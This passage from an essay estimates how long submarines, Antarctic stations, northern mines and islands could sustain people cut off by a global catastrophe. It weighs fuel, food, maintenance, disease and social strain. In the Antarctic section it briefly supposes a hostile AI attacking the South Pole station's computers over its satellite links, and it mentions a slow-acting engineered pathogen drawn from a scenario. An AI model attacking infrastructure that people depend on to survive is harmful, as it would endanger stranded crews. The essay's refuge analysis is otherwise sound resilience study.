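| 20 tubes of mixed supplies, limited by volume | 2.5 kg | 1,210 days |
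| 1 tube of dry rice | 0.6 kg | 403 days |

With Turchin and Green's own allowance, limited volume reduces endurance from five years to about two, or to less than two with 20 tubes. Tighter packing and a smaller allowance could recover some of the difference.

The last row of the table comes from a remark they make in passing. Six hundred grams of dry rice contains about 2,100 kilocalories, enough to sustain an inactive adult for a day. For the 155 people aboard, that is 93 kg a day, or 34 tonnes a year. Rice packs at about 0.8 tonnes per cubic metre, so one missile tube would hold more than a year's supply. A five-year supply would weigh 170 tonnes, about an eighth of the load in the original calculation.

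Nobody could live on rice alone for that long. It has no vitamin C, so scurvy would appear within months, and white rice has so little thiamine that the crew would also risk beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart. The diet would also be short of protein. But a year of vitamin tablets for the whole crew would weigh less than one crew member, and dried beans or milk powder would supply the protein, making the diet adequate, though miserable. Food runs out first on today's submarines because navies stock them with decent meals for a patrol of known length. A navy that wanted to carry several years of plain calories could find the space.

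British boats may have that space already. *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that they have 16 missile tubes, of which in practice only eight hold missiles. Rice in two of the empty tubes would feed 140 people for more than two years. The navy would have to keep the tubes dry, give the crew a way into them from inside the boat, and adjust the ballast as the crew ate the rice.

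An American crew on patrol cannot store supplies in its working missile tubes, because they normally contain missiles. Unloading a Trident takes a crane and a specially equipped jetty. Even if a crew managed to empty its tubes after a catastrophe, it would still have to find hundreds of tonnes of supplies to put in them.

### Without a dockyard

Turchin and Green set a separate limit of five years on a submarine that cannot be overhauled, which matches the five years of supplies only by coincidence. Weed and barnacles grow on the hull and seawater corrodes it, so navies dock their submarines every few years to clean and repair them. Turchin and Green give no calculation for this limit and say only that it "looks" like the maximum with current technology.

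Altman and Newdick published photographs of Vengeance after seven months at sea. Brown-green growth covered the hull, rust ran down it, and the masts were worn. Many of the rubbery tiles that absorb sonar had fallen off, and the metal underneath had corroded. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, saw this as the sign of a job well done. Most of this damage matters less for a refuge than for a warship. Growth slows a boat and lost tiles make it easier to detect, but neither affects the air supply inside.

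Machinery faults are more dangerous, though in each of the following cases the boat had a base to return to. The boat that relieved Vengeance developed a problem soon after sailing and had to return to Faslane for help, which kept Vengeance out for at least another week. Nukewatch cites a report in The Sun that an electrical fire in 2022 forced HMS Victorious to abandon its patrol. *Under pressure Starmer welcomes nuclear sub from longest ever patrol*, by the British anti-nuclear group CND, describes a faulty depth gauge that sent another boat plunging towards the seabed before the crew recovered.

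Five years is about nine patrols of 200 days. If the chance of a fault that the crew cannot repair is $p$ on each patrol, the chance of getting through all nine without one is $(1-p)^9$. That is 63 per cent if $p$ is 5 per cent, and 39 per cent if $p$ is 10 per cent. No navy publishes a value for $p$, and it would surely rise as parts wore out and spares ran low. The British boats entered service between 27 and 33 years ago, and the UK Defence Journal reports that unplanned defects become more frequent with age.

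Turchin and Green reasonably reply that a refuge could operate differently from a warship. It could sit still in deep water near a port to reduce wear on its engines, and in most catastrophes it could surface once the worst had passed. It could also carry far more spares, along with metal 3D printers to make parts nobody had thought to bring. These measures might well add years to its life. But a printer cannot replace a cracked pressure hull or a pump too large to fit through the hatches, and the crew would have to do work that normally takes hundreds of dockyard specialists.

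In the longest recent British deployment, HMS Audacious, an attack submarine, spent 363 days away from its base on the Clyde (Royal Navy, 2023). Its crew rotated and took leave, and the boat had planned maintenance along the way, so the deployment shows only that a year away is possible with outside help. The longest publicly recorded period without such help is seven months, and five years is more than eight times as long.

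### Illness and strain

Submariners are young, and navies screen them before they sail, so most medical problems on patrol are minor. Schwartz, a doctor who served on a Polaris-era American missile submarine, told Navy Medicine that heartburn was often the worst complaint and that corpsmen, enlisted sailors with medical training, provided most of the daily care. When one man broke his leg badly, the medical team set it in plaster and the boat stayed on patrol.

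The crew's chances get worse over several years. Appendicitis strikes about one person in a thousand each year, so a crew of 155 could expect roughly one case in five years. Antibiotics often cure it, as long as there are some left. Cancer, bad teeth and serious burns would be harder to treat, and a crew that lost its few reactor specialists could not replace them.

A sealed hull keeps out new infections, but one already aboard when the hatches close can spread, because the crew share the same air, washrooms and mess tables. In 2020, COVID-19 infected more than 1,200 of some 4,800 sailors on the American aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt, a much larger ship. Diseases that cause symptoms soon after infection would tend to die out early in a patrol, since nobody new comes aboard.

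A pathogen that spreads for months before it makes anyone ill, like the one in *AI 2027*, could defeat this protection. If it spread for 100 days before causing illness, half of all boats on 200-day patrols would have sailed after its release, and some of their crews would be carrying it. American patrols average 77 days, so nearly every American boat at sea would have left port since the release. Longer patrols make a submarine a better refuge from this kind of weapon, though they are bad for crews. Taking on food at sea or meeting another submarine would undo this benefit. Turchin and Green suggest such meetings as a way for crews to help each other, but they recognize the danger of infection.

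The evidence on mental strain is mostly testimony. Utley describes repeating the same routines for seven months within a space of about 30 metres, and he is sure that some of the Vengeance crew will have major mental health problems in a few years. Sailors receive one 40-word message a week, and the navy removes any bad news from it. Evans mentions an official investigation that found bullying, misogyny and at least one report of rape in the submarine service. A service with these problems is a poor basis for a community that might have to stay together for years.

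Turchin and Green are more hopeful. They know of no case of mass psychosis on a submarine and credit careful selection, good food, films and exercise. But they were thinking of crews who change over every three months, and British crews now stay at sea more than twice as long. All these crews expected to go home. After a catastrophe most of their families might be dead, as Turchin and Green acknowledge, and we can't learn from any patrol on record how 140 people in that position would run a reactor.

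### Converting an old submarine

Turchin and Green propose stripping a retired submarine of its missiles and secret equipment and filling the space with food, seeds and tools. They suggest painting the boat yellow so that nobody mistakes it for a warship, and having it broadcast a sound signal for the same reason, which the crew could switch off. The crew would come from rival powers, perhaps under the United Nations flag, and would include scientists, as well as former naval officers to command the boat and run the reactor.

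They put the cost at between $100 million and $1 billion. The top of that range is more believable, because the American cruise-missile conversions of the 2000s came to roughly $1 billion each. Those boats were only about 20 years old, whereas an Ohio that retires at the end of its service will be around 40, with a worn hull and a reactor near the end of its fuel. Refitting old nuclear submarines is also slow. HMS Vanguard's refuelling and overhaul ran four years late.

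Turchin and Green's paper leaves it unclear how long a converted submarine could last. The text gives five years of supplies, but the cost table lists only six months of surface independence, with 100 to 300 people aboard. Vengeance managed longer than six months with its missiles on board. Two years seems reasonable for a submarine with well-filled missile tubes and a great many spare parts. The plainest diet could make the food last well beyond that, but the machinery would then be the limit.

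A single converted submarine would also need to be at sea, or ready to go, when a catastrophe began. Britain needs four submarines to keep one on patrol, and even so its patrols have grown to seven months. Turchin and Green propose keeping the refuge almost stationary near its port, where engineers could maintain it and crews could change over without a long voyage. However, each changeover would expose those on board to any disease circulating on land.

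## How long polar stations and remote mines could last

Polar stations and remote mines have air and snow or lake water nearby, but unlike submarines they need regular fuel deliveries. Ships, trucks or ski planes can bring diesel in bulk during only part of the year, so how long the people there could last depends heavily on the time of year when deliveries stop.

### The Antarctic supply year

Antarctica has no permanent inhabitants. The CIA estimates that about 5,000 people are there in summer and 1,100 in winter. Around 40 stations stay open all year, so the average winter crew has fewer than 30 people. The U.S. Antarctic Program's *2025-2026 Science Planning Summary* estimates the 2026 winter crews of its three stations at 188 for McMurdo, 45 for the South Pole and 20 for Palmer, which together make up nearly a quarter of the continent's winter population.

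Ships bring supplies to McMurdo, on the coast. In January 2026 a tanker arrived from Greece after an American icebreaker cut a seven-mile channel through the sea ice. *MSC Concludes Operation Deep Freeze 2026 Cargo Operations in Antarctica* (Cannon, 2026) reports that a cargo ship followed on 4 February. Everything bound for the South Pole passes through McMurdo. The US National Science Foundation's *South Pole Station Master Plan* (2025) describes three tractor convoys a year that haul about 300,000 gallons of fuel across the ice (a US gallon is 3.8 litres). Ski-equipped aircraft bring another 150,000. The last plane leaves the Pole in mid-February, and nothing more arrives until November.

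Other countries follow a similar calendar. Concordia, a French and Italian station, is 1,200 km inland, according to ESA's *Passing the torch in Antarctica*. It loses its air link in February, and temperatures there can fall to −80°C. British Antarctic Survey's *From tsunamis to sheathbills* (2026) reports that the British supply ship made its last calls of the season at Rothera and two island stations before winter set in. In Australian Antarctic Division's *Feeding the troops*, the man who orders the food says he works out what an average person eats in a year and then rounds up, in case the ship is late or bad weather strands extra people.

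### Fuel and food at the South Pole

The NSF's plan contains nearly everything needed to work out the South Pole's endurance. The station must get through about 274 days without deliveries, and it needs roughly 425,000 gallons on hand when it closes for the winter. Its power plant supplies an average of 600 kilowatts and gets about 14 kilowatt-hours from each gallon. Daily use is therefore

$$\frac{600\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h}}{14\ \text{kWh per gallon}} \approx 1{,}029\ \text{gallons}$$

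At that rate, 425,000 gallons would last 413 days. A crew that lost contact in mid-February would have power until early April of the following year, after the next winter has begun. Filling every tank to its safe limit, including the 68,000 gallons of emergency reserve kept outside the main store, would in theory add about 85 days, but the actual gain would be smaller because the pipes cannot draw up the last of the fuel in each tank.

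Much of the electricity runs telescopes, a neutrino detector and computers, all of which survivors could switch off. They could also move into part of the building. COMNAP's *Antarctic Station Catalogue* (2017), from the council of national Antarctic programmes, notes that the station can close some areas when its population falls for the winter. One of the station's two halves, Pod B, has its own generator, beds and kitchen, and the crew can seal it off in an emergency. The table shows how long the fuel would last at smaller loads. The right-hand column is for a catastrophe that strikes in mid-November, after a normal winter has used about 282,000 gallons, and stops the new season's deliveries.

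| Average load | Fuel lasts, from mid-February | Fuel lasts, from mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| 600 kW (normal) | 413 days | 139 days |
| 400 kW | 620 days | 209 days |
| 300 kW | 826 days | 278 days |
| 200 kW | 1,240 days | 418 days |

The lower rows are optimistic. Large diesel engines waste fuel when they run far below capacity, though the station has a smaller engine that might suit a light load. Heat is a harder problem. The engines turn well over half the fuel's energy into heat, and the station recovers some of this to warm its rooms. Cutting electricity output to a third would also cut this heat to roughly a third, so the crew would have to abandon much of the building or burn extra fuel to stay warm. Halving the load seems achievable, but cutting it by two-thirds through an Antarctic winter might not be.

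The food reserve is harder to estimate. The NSF's figure of 24,354 meals a year is far too low for people who eat three times a day, so it probably counts a full day's food as one meal. An average of 128 people for 105 days of summer and 42 people for 260 days of winter would need 24,360 days' worth of food, which is almost the same number. If the storerooms hold that much when the station closes, a winter crew of 42 could eat normally for 580 days. The true reserve may be larger, since the station orders most of its food years ahead and keeps it deep-frozen, according to brr.fyi (2023), a blog by someone who wintered there. The freezer needs no power because the South Pole stays below freezing all year.

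On these assumptions, the station's fuel would run out after 413 days at normal consumption, before its food. If the crew halved the electrical load, the fuel would last 826 days and the food would run out first, after 580 days. Cutting rations to 70 per cent as well would make the food last 829 days. With both measures, the station could last about two and a quarter years, several times as long as an ordinary submarine patrol.

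A full summer staff of 150, stranded by a disaster in early February, would eat the same stores in only 162 days.

### Ice, water and repairs

The buildings would also have to last two and a quarter years. The fuel tanks stand inside a steel arch from 1974 that is now under the snow. The ice is pushing the arch's floor up and its roof down, and the NSF expects the tanks' safety valves to touch the ceiling in less than ten years. The power plant is in a similar arch with a similar amount of time left. In the garage, the gap between the workshop roof and the arch has shrunk from three feet to six inches.

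Snow drifts against everything above the surface, and clearing it takes more than 25,000 gallons of fuel a year, enough for 24 days of normal power. Survivors could let the snow bury the observatories, but they would have to keep the exhausts, doors and air intakes clear, and 65 per cent of the vehicles they would use are past their service life.

The station's water comes from a cavity that hot water melts in the ice sheet. The pump runs continuously, and every year staff must pull it out and bore the access hole again. A new well can take six years to install, including shipping the parts. If the existing well failed, a portable melter could supply a winter crew, but they would have to shovel snow into it in the dark.

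Renewable power could remove much of the dependence on fuel. Babinec, Baring-Gould and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of renewable energy for power generation at the South Pole*, modelled a system of solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and diesel engines. For a steady load of 170 kilowatts, the cheapest version cut diesel use by 95 per cent, from about 290 gallons a day to about 15, and paid for itself in about two years. At that rate, the South Pole's winter fuel stock would last longer than the crew, the turbines or the batteries. So far the station has only a few solar panels on its overflow housing and one broken wind turbine.

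Funding for such projects is uncertain. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, though Congress restored most of it in January 2026. The NSF also moved to give up the icebreaker Nathaniel B. Palmer, one of its two Antarctic research ships. Neither change reduced the fuel already stored at the stations, but in the longer term the NSF may put off lifting or replacing the buried structures. A crew cut off in the 2030s would then start with a power plant already pressing against its roof.

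### The fire at Vostok

Russia's Vostok station stands on the high ice sheet about 1,400 km from the coast. From late February to mid-November, the cold prevents aircraft and tractors from reaching it. On 12 April 1982, fire broke out in the power plant. The Conversation's *Building a telescope in the coldest place on Earth* describes a 15-minute blaze that killed one man and destroyed all three diesel engines and their backups. The survivors had no electricity, heat or light, and the nearest help was eight months away.

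The main danger was cold, not hunger. A healthy adult can live for weeks without eating, while an unheated hut at −60°C becomes deadly within hours or days. Thirst is the next danger, because all water at an inland station comes from melted snow. Melting enough to give 42 people three litres each takes about 18 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly the energy in two litres of diesel. But burning diesel requires a working stove, and the crew at Vostok had relied on an electric melter.

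The crew found an old engine from an ice-drilling project and got it running. AARI (2017), the Russian institute for Arctic and Antarctic research, gives its output as 16 kilowatts, enough for the radio and some lamps. Veterans in Moscow remembered a scrapped engine under the snow nearby, and the crew spent two months restoring it. They also made five stoves out of gas cylinders. According to Gateway to Russia's *How do Russians survive in extreme polar conditions?*, the air beside a stove reached 25 to 30°C, but two metres away it was at freezing point. They made candles from paraffin and asbestos rope in the geophysicists' stores. A tractor convoy reached them after 227 days, and everyone who had survived the fire was still alive.

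The fuel at Vostok had survived, and the crew needed only something to burn it in. Without fuel, their skill with engines would have helped them little. The Soviet and Russian expeditions have treated fuel as the deciding factor since the station's early years. They closed Vostok for the winter three times, the last in 2003, because the tractors had not delivered enough fuel.

Modern stations plan for fire. The crew at the South Pole can retreat into Pod B, and the Australian Antarctic Division keeps emergency food containers at its continental stations in case the main store burns down. The designers of these precautions probably did not have a hostile AI in mind. The South Pole has satellite links for about 16 hours a day, with a backup system to fill the gaps, so an AI could attack the station's computers over the network even in midwinter, when no person could get there. A crew that suspected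 an attack could unplug the links and run the engines by hand, but it would then get no more news from elsewhere.

### McMurdo and the coast

McMurdo is in a much stronger position. *MSC Chartered Ship Completes Fuel Delivery for Operation Deep Freeze 2026* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the January tanker delivered nearly 5 million gallons of diesel, plus smaller amounts of aviation fuel and petrol, and that this is all the fuel the station needs for two years. The Antarctic Sun's *Fueling up* (2014) recorded a delivery of about 3.5 million gallons, meant to supply both McMurdo and the South Pole until the next annual tanker. For a refuge, the larger delivery is the most useful recent change in Antarctic supply, because the station can now miss one tanker without running out of fuel.

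A full load of fuel lasts McMurdo two years in normal use, which includes flights, convoys to the South Pole and a summer population of around 950. A winter crew with no aircraft to fuel would need much less. If it used a third as much, a full load would last six years. By December 2026, though, McMurdo had probably burned more than 40 per cent of the fuel the tanker brought.

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for food. A ship brings nearly all of it once a year. Foodservice Equipment & Supplies' *McMurdo Station* puts the frozen share at 98 per cent. After the February delivery, the stores must feed about 188 people through 200 days of winter and 952 people through the 124 days of summer before the next ship:

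$$188 \times 200 + 952 \times 124 \approx 155{,}600\ \text{person-days}$$

If the summer staff never came, the 188 could live on this for 828 days. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because aircraft normally bring part of the summer's fresh food. McMurdo's frozen food is also more vulnerable than the South Pole's, because a long power cut in January could ruin much of it. Summer temperatures at McMurdo can rise above 10°C, so the station keeps this food in a powered warehouse, according to the trade magazine Food Quality & Safety.

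January would be a bad month to be cut off, because the station then has its largest population and its lowest supplies. If the supply ship never came, the eight or nine hundred people there would be in more trouble than the winter crew they had replaced.

The people at the South Pole might do best to leave in the first summer. A crew from McMurdo, where the convoy tractors are based, could drive roughly 1,600 km to collect them. Forty-five extra people would hardly change how long McMurdo could last, and they would include more mechanics, since support staff at the Pole outnumber scientists by about four to one in winter.

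### Greenhouses and hunting

The South Pole's greenhouse grows very small amounts of salad and herbs. A more ambitious German project at the Neumayer III station grew 268 kg of vegetables in nine and a half months in 2018, on 12.5 square metres of shelves. Most of the crop was lettuce, cucumbers and tomatoes, which are largely water. The harvest was valuable for vitamins and morale, but it contained only about 45,000 kilocalories, enough to feed one person for 18 days.

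Growing staple crops under lamps would take a lot of power and be a poor use of fuel for a station with limited diesel. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the electricity ends up as food energy, because of losses in the lamps, the limits of photosynthesis and the parts of the plant that people can't eat. An adult eats about 2.9 kilowatt-hours of food a day. At 1.5 per cent efficiency, each person would need around 8 kilowatts of lighting running day and night, and 42 people would need about 340 kilowatts.

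Crews on the coast could eat seals, penguins and fish. In 1912 six members of Scott's last expedition survived a winter in an ice cave on seal and penguin meat and a little of their own food. In 1916 all 22 of the men Shackleton left on Elephant Island survived four and a half months there on much the same diet. A Weddell seal weighs about 400 kg and, because of its blubber, contains more than a million kilocalories, enough to feed one person for about 400 days. The blubber can also serve as fuel, and fresh seal meat prevents scurvy. McMurdo's winter crew would need one seal every two days, or around 170 a year. The colonies nearby produce several hundred pups a year, so hunters might be able to kill that many for a time. They would have to kill most of them in spring and summer, because the seals stay mainly under the ice in the dark months.

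Antarctica has nothing to hunt inland, and crops cannot grow outdoors even on the coast. A winter crew has no ship or aircraft that can cross the Southern Ocean, so it must survive on its supplies until someone comes. In a limited AI disaster, survivors in New Zealand or Chile may be able to send a ship within two or three years. If no one can, even the crew of the best-supplied station will eventually die.

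### Infection and conflict

COVID-19 reached Antarctica despite its remoteness. In December 2020 the virus infected 36 people at Chile's O'Higgins base. A year later it reached Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station, where about two-thirds of the 25 staff caught it, although all were vaccinated and had tested negative and quarantined on the way. In late 2022 an outbreak at McMurdo infected roughly a tenth of the station's population, and the NSF stopped most travel to the continent for two weeks. These outbreaks began while ships or planes were still coming and going.

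Months without visitors give better, but not perfect, protection. In 1969, six of the 12 men wintering at a British base on Adelaide Island came down with colds one after another, 17 weeks after their last contact with anyone else. It is still unclear where the virus had been in the meantime.

The winter closure would also help against a pathogen that spreads silently for 100 days, the case already considered for submarines. The South Pole is closed for about 260 days a year, and a crew would have escaped the pathogen if it had been shut in for at least 100 days when the deaths began. A crew has been shut in that long on about 160 days of the year, or 44 per cent of the time. If the deaths began in summer, the newest arrivals would probably be carrying the pathogen.

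Other illnesses need treatment before spring. In August 2026 an aircraft made a dangerous winter flight to McMurdo to fetch a member of the American programme who needed treatment (Boggs, 2026, *Medical emergency prompts risky winter rescue at Antartica's McMurdo Station*). After a catastrophe, such a patient would depend on the station's own doctor. In 1961 the doctor at a Soviet station developed appendicitis and had to remove his own appendix, helped by a driver and a meteorologist.

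At Concordia, a winter crew of 12 wore badges for ten months that recorded who was close to whom. Space Daily's *Spending more time near crewmates in extreme isolation* (2026) reports that more time at close range was associated with more conflict, more mistrust and poorer performance. Rojas's *A 12 person crew wore proximity badges* (2026) describes the same pattern among individuals, with those most often near colleagues reporting the most suspicion. The badges could not distinguish a friendly meal from an argument, and one crew of 12 is too little evidence to show whether closeness led to conflict or the reverse, since people already in dispute may have to spend more time together to resolve it. Still, the result suggests that moving everyone into half the building to save fuel might increase conflict.

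Serious violence is rare, but it happens. In 2018 a man at Russia's Bellingshausen station stabbed a colleague. Early in 2025 a member of the small team at South Africa's SANAE IV base accused another by email of assault and threats, when the relief ship was still most of a year away.

### Arctic stations

Arctic stations have the same dark winters but are usually less cut off. In Svalbard, the research settlement of Ny-Ålesund is a short flight from a town of more than 2,000 people. Canada's military station at Alert, the northernmost inhabited place in the world, gets supplies by air throughout the year. Reindeer, musk oxen, seals and fish live around many Arctic coasts, and Indigenous communities have fed themselves there for thousands of years, which nobody has done in Antarctica. However, infected people or an armed enemy could also reach Arctic stations more easily.

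A new Arctic station comes closer to Antarctic isolation. ESA's *Arctic isolation for science* (2026) describes the Tara Polar Station, a vessel built to freeze into the sea ice and drift with it. A dozen people, one of them a doctor, will stay aboard for eight months, including 120 days of continuous night. The average winter temperature of −25°C is much milder than the South Pole's, so the crew would have more time to repair a heating failure. But they must be able to sail somewhere when the drifting ice releases the vessel.

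### Mines on a winter road

Some mines are as remote as polar stations but keep far more people and fuel on site. The diamond mines in Canada's Northwest Territories have no permanent road. Each winter crews build an ice road about 400 km long, mostly across frozen lakes. It opens around the start of February and lasts about two months, during which trucks must deliver a year's fuel, cement, explosives and heavy parts. In the record season of 2007 they carried more than 330,000 tonnes. In 2006, warm weather closed the road early, and the mines had to fly in fuel at great expense. Other northern mines, such as Mary River on Baffin Island, receive their bulk supplies by ship in summer.

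The Diavik mine is on an island in a lake 300 km north-east of Yellowknife. At full production it employed over 1,000 people, about half of them on site at a time, and burned about 60 million litres of diesel a year. That is about 160,000 litres a day, some 40 times the South Pole's consumption. Nearly all of it was used to move and process rock or heat the works. If 100 survivors shut the mine down and lived in the camp on 300 kilowatts, they would need about 1,950 litres a day. Even if the catastrophe came just before the road opened, with a tenth of the year's fuel left, they would have enough for eight years. The diesel might go bad before they finished it, although cold storage slows this. The mine also had four wind turbines, which worked through the winter.

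Food would run out much sooner. Aircraft changed the crews every few weeks and also brought fresh food, so there was little reason to store a year's worth. Suppose a mine with 500 people on site holds 30 days' food. If 400 of them fly out in the first days, the food will last the remaining 100 for 150 days. If the planes have already stopped, it will last all 500 for a month, or six weeks on short rations.

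Hunting would not make up the food shortage for long. A caribou yields perhaps 50 kg of lean meat, enough to give one person energy for 26 days, so 100 people would need about 1,400 animals a year. The Bathurst herd, which ranges across this region, fell from around 470,000 in 1986 to about 6,000 in 2021. The lakes have trout, but the fish grow slowly in such cold water. A mine that stored two years of rice and beans for 100 people would be a far better refuge than most, and the food would cost very little compared with the mine's fuel. Its workshops, welders and mechanics would also help keep the generators running.

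Survivors at a Canadian mine can reach Yellowknife by tractor or snowmobile once the lakes freeze, whereas no one can drive out of Antarctica.

Mines have two weaknesses as refuges. First, new people arrive every few weeks, so a pathogen that spread silently for 100 days would almost certainly reach the camp before it began to kill. In February 2021 an outbreak of about 20 COVID-19 cases stopped production at Gahcho Kué, another of the diamond mines. Other companies had already sent local workers home on full pay, for fear that they would carry the virus between the camps and northern villages. Second, mines close, and a mine that has stopped producing no longer needs full tanks or a large crew. Diavik's owner planned to end production there in early 2026, and the neighbouring Ekati mine laid off hundreds of workers in 2025.

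### Underground

People at a mine might try to shelter in the tunnels from poisonous air or a drone attack, but the tunnels depend on machinery at the surface.

Air is the most urgent need. A resting person breathes out about half a cubic metre of carbon dioxide a day. A tunnel one kilometre long, five metres wide and five metres high holds 25,000 cubic metres of air. If 100 people sealed themselves inside, after about 15 days the carbon dioxide would reach 3 per cent, enough to cause headaches and laboured breathing. Any diesel engine running in the tunnel would make the air dangerous much sooner, which is why working mines need powerful fans.

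Water seeps into most mines, and pumps must remove it constantly. At Diavik the ore lies under a lake bed, behind dykes that hold the water back. If the power failed, the lower levels would begin to flood, and a crew sheltering there would have to move up.

How hot a mine gets depends on its depth and the local climate. In northern Canada the ground near the surface is several degrees below freezing, so if the temperature rises by 25°C per kilometre, the rock 500 metres down is only about 8°C. Where the surface rock averages 15°C, the same increase with depth gives 40°C at one kilometre and over 50°C at one and a half. People could not live at those temperatures for long without refrigeration.

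Mines have emergency chambers with sealed doors, bottled oxygen and chemicals that absorb carbon dioxide. Their designers assume that rescuers are on the way. American rules for coal mines require 96 hours of breathable air, and many chambers in other mines hold enough for 36 hours.

The best-known case of people surviving longer than such a shelter was stocked for is the collapse at the San José copper and gold mine in Chile, which trapped 33 men on 5 August 2010. They were about 700 metres down, in air above 30°C. They made a few days' food in their refuge last more than two weeks by eating a spoonful or two of tuna, a biscuit and a little milk every other day, and they drank water stored for the machines. Unlike people in a sealed chamber, they could move through some two kilometres of open tunnel, and enough air reached them through the broken ground.

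All 33 miners came out alive after 69 days, but they had gone without deliveries for only the first 17 and were already starving by then. A drill reached them on day 17, and rescuers sent food, water and medicine down the borehole for the remaining 52 days.

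## How long island populations could last

An island with soil, fresh water and fish may never run out of food, so how long its population lasts may depend on fuel, medicine, tools, or the number of adults fit to work. Which of these runs short first depends on how the islanders live now.

| Island | People | Local food | Link with outside | Likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tristan da Cunha | About 230 | Potatoes, fish, lobster, cattle, sheep | Ships from Cape Town, about a week away | Diesel and medicine |
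| North Sentinel | Perhaps 50 to 200 | Everything they eat | None | Health, if anyone brings an infection |
| Kerguelen | About 45 | Wild animals, fish, mussels, cabbage | Ship from Réunion, about four times a year | Fuel and stored food |
| Iceland | About 390,000 | Fish, lamb, milk, greenhouse vegetables | Ships and aircraft | Fuel for fishing boats |
| New Zealand | About 5.3 million | Several times its needs | Ships and aircraft | Diesel |

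### Outposts and small communities

Tristan da Cunha, a British volcanic island in the South Atlantic, is 2,800 km from Cape Town and has no airstrip. The islanders sell rock lobster to pay for flour, diesel, medicine and nearly all their manufactured goods. Diesel generators power the settlement, so without deliveries the freezers and hospital equipment would soon stop. Food would probably last, because 230 people living on potatoes alone would need about 350 tonnes a year, which 18 hectares could supply at a modest 20 tonnes a hectare. The islanders have been nearly this isolated before. Around the First World War they went about ten years without mail, and by some accounts no ship called between 1909 and 1919.

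Pitcairn, in the South Pacific, has fewer than 50 people, many of them elderly. They fish and grow fruit and vegetables, but a ship from New Zealand brings their fuel and most other goods. The ship cannot dock, so the islanders unload it with longboats. With so few people, the loss of five fit adults could do more harm than running out of diesel.

The people of North Sentinel, in the Bay of Bengal, import nothing. They hunt, fish and gather on about 60 square kilometres of forest and reef, and make arrowheads from iron they salvage from shipwrecks. India forbids visits, and the Sentinelese drive off or kill people who land. After the 2004 tsunami, one of them aimed an arrow at the helicopter that came to check on them. Turchin and Green suggest that if everyone else disappeared, the Sentinelese might carry on unchanged.

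Contact with outsiders is the main danger to the Sentinelese. In 1880 a British officer took six of them to Port Blair, where the two adults soon fell ill and died. The neighbouring Great Andamanese, once several thousand people, now number about 50, largely because of diseases that colonists brought. Most of the world's other uncontacted peoples live in the Amazon, where loggers and miners can reach them more easily. All these peoples already live without outside supplies, which no submarine crew or polar station can do.

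The climate at Kerguelen's scientific station is cold but far milder than Antarctica's, so a heating failure would not kill the crew within days. The 3,000 sheep that Turchin and Green mention were a farmed flock on one small island, and the managers of the nature reserve appear to have removed them in the 2010s. Slaughtering a quarter of such a flock each year, at 50,000 kilocalories an animal, would have yielded 37.5 million kilocalories, slightly less than the 41 million or so that 45 people need a year. A few thousand reindeer remain on the main island, along with rabbits, seals, trout and a wild cabbage that sailors once ate to prevent scurvy.

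A crew that took refuge on Kerguelen might not know how to live there. A French company tried sheep farming on the islands in the 1910s and 1920s, but its last settlers left around 1931. Today's staff come on contracts and raise no children there. A crew that learned to hunt might live out their lives on Kerguelen, but they would have trouble leaving because the islands have no trees to build boats with.

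### Settlements that lasted and settlements that ended

Turchin and Green write that Polynesians survived on islands for millennia, but the record is shorter on the most isolated islands. They list Easter Island as having supported several thousand people for over 1,000 years, though radiocarbon dates now put the first settlement at around 1200, some five centuries before a Dutch ship arrived in 1722. They also list more than 1,000 years for the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, but archaeologists now think the Moriori settled there around 1500. The Moriori could not grow tropical crops in the cold, and lived on seals, fish, shellfish and birds. Three to five centuries without trade is still much longer than any refuge would need to wait out a drone attack or a pandemic.

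Other settlements did not last, and even those without metal or engines could depend on trade. Polynesians lived on Pitcairn and on nearby Henderson, a raised coral island with no good stone for tools. Archaeologists have found that Henderson's people imported volcanic stone from Pitcairn and pearl shell for fish hooks from Mangareva, several hundred kilometres away. These imports stopped in about 1500, and both islands were empty when Europeans reached them in the 17th and 18th centuries. Nobody knows whether the last inhabitants died there or sailed away.

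The last 36 inhabitants of St Kilda, off western Scotland, left in 1930 at their own request. They had lived largely on seabirds, which were still plentiful. But young people had been emigrating for decades, influenza had killed four men in 1926, and too few fit men remained to row the boats and climb for birds. Tristan nearly met the same end in 1885, when 15 men drowned trying to reach a passing ship, leaving mostly women and children. The danger in both cases was the loss of able-bodied men, which a count of food and fuel would have missed.

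An eruption forced Tristan da Cunha's whole population of 264 to leave in 1961. They could reach a neighbouring islet in their own boats, but they needed passing and naval ships to get to Cape Town, and such ships might not be available after a global catastrophe. The islanders spent the next two years in England, then voted by 148 to 5 to go home.

St Kilda was also the site of a small, accidental refuge. In August 1727 three men and eight boys landed on a sea stack to catch young gannets. Smallpox then broke out in the village, and nobody was well enough to fetch them. They survived on the rock for nine months by eating birds and fish. When they came home, they found that most of the village had died.

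### Keeping out influenza in 1918

The 1918 influenza reached nearly every inhabited part of the world, but American Samoa recorded no deaths from it. Its governor, US naval officer John Poyer, heard about the epidemic by radio. He quarantined arriving ships, and villagers patrolled the shore to turn back boats from Western Samoa, only about 65 km away. The restrictions lasted into 1920.

Western Samoa, then administered by New Zealand, let passengers ashore from the steamer Talune on 7 November 1918, though some were ill. About 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population. American Samoa had much the same climate and way of life, so its border controls probably account for most of the difference in deaths.

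New Caledonia kept the 1918 influenza out until 1921. Australia quarantined ships from October 1918 and delayed the epidemic until early 1919. It lost a smaller share of its people than New Zealand, where about 9,000 died. The virus reached Iceland, but guards on roads and river crossings kept it out of the north and east.

These quarantines worked because influenza makes people ill within a few days of infection, so holding a ship for a week was usually enough to show whether anyone aboard was sick. The quarantines also depended on advance warning, which Poyer had, and he could see what had happened in nearby Western Samoa.

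### Ranking island nations

In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) asked which countries would make the best refuges from a disease that threatened humanity. They acknowledged that they had not explored how quickly each country could close its borders, or whether a large island within a country, such as Tasmania, might be a better choice.

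Their follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), added five factors and looked at how islands had done early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It combined 14 existing global indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored highest, at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. The scores show how well each country does on the chosen measures, not its chance of survival, and choosing or weighting the measures differently could change the order.

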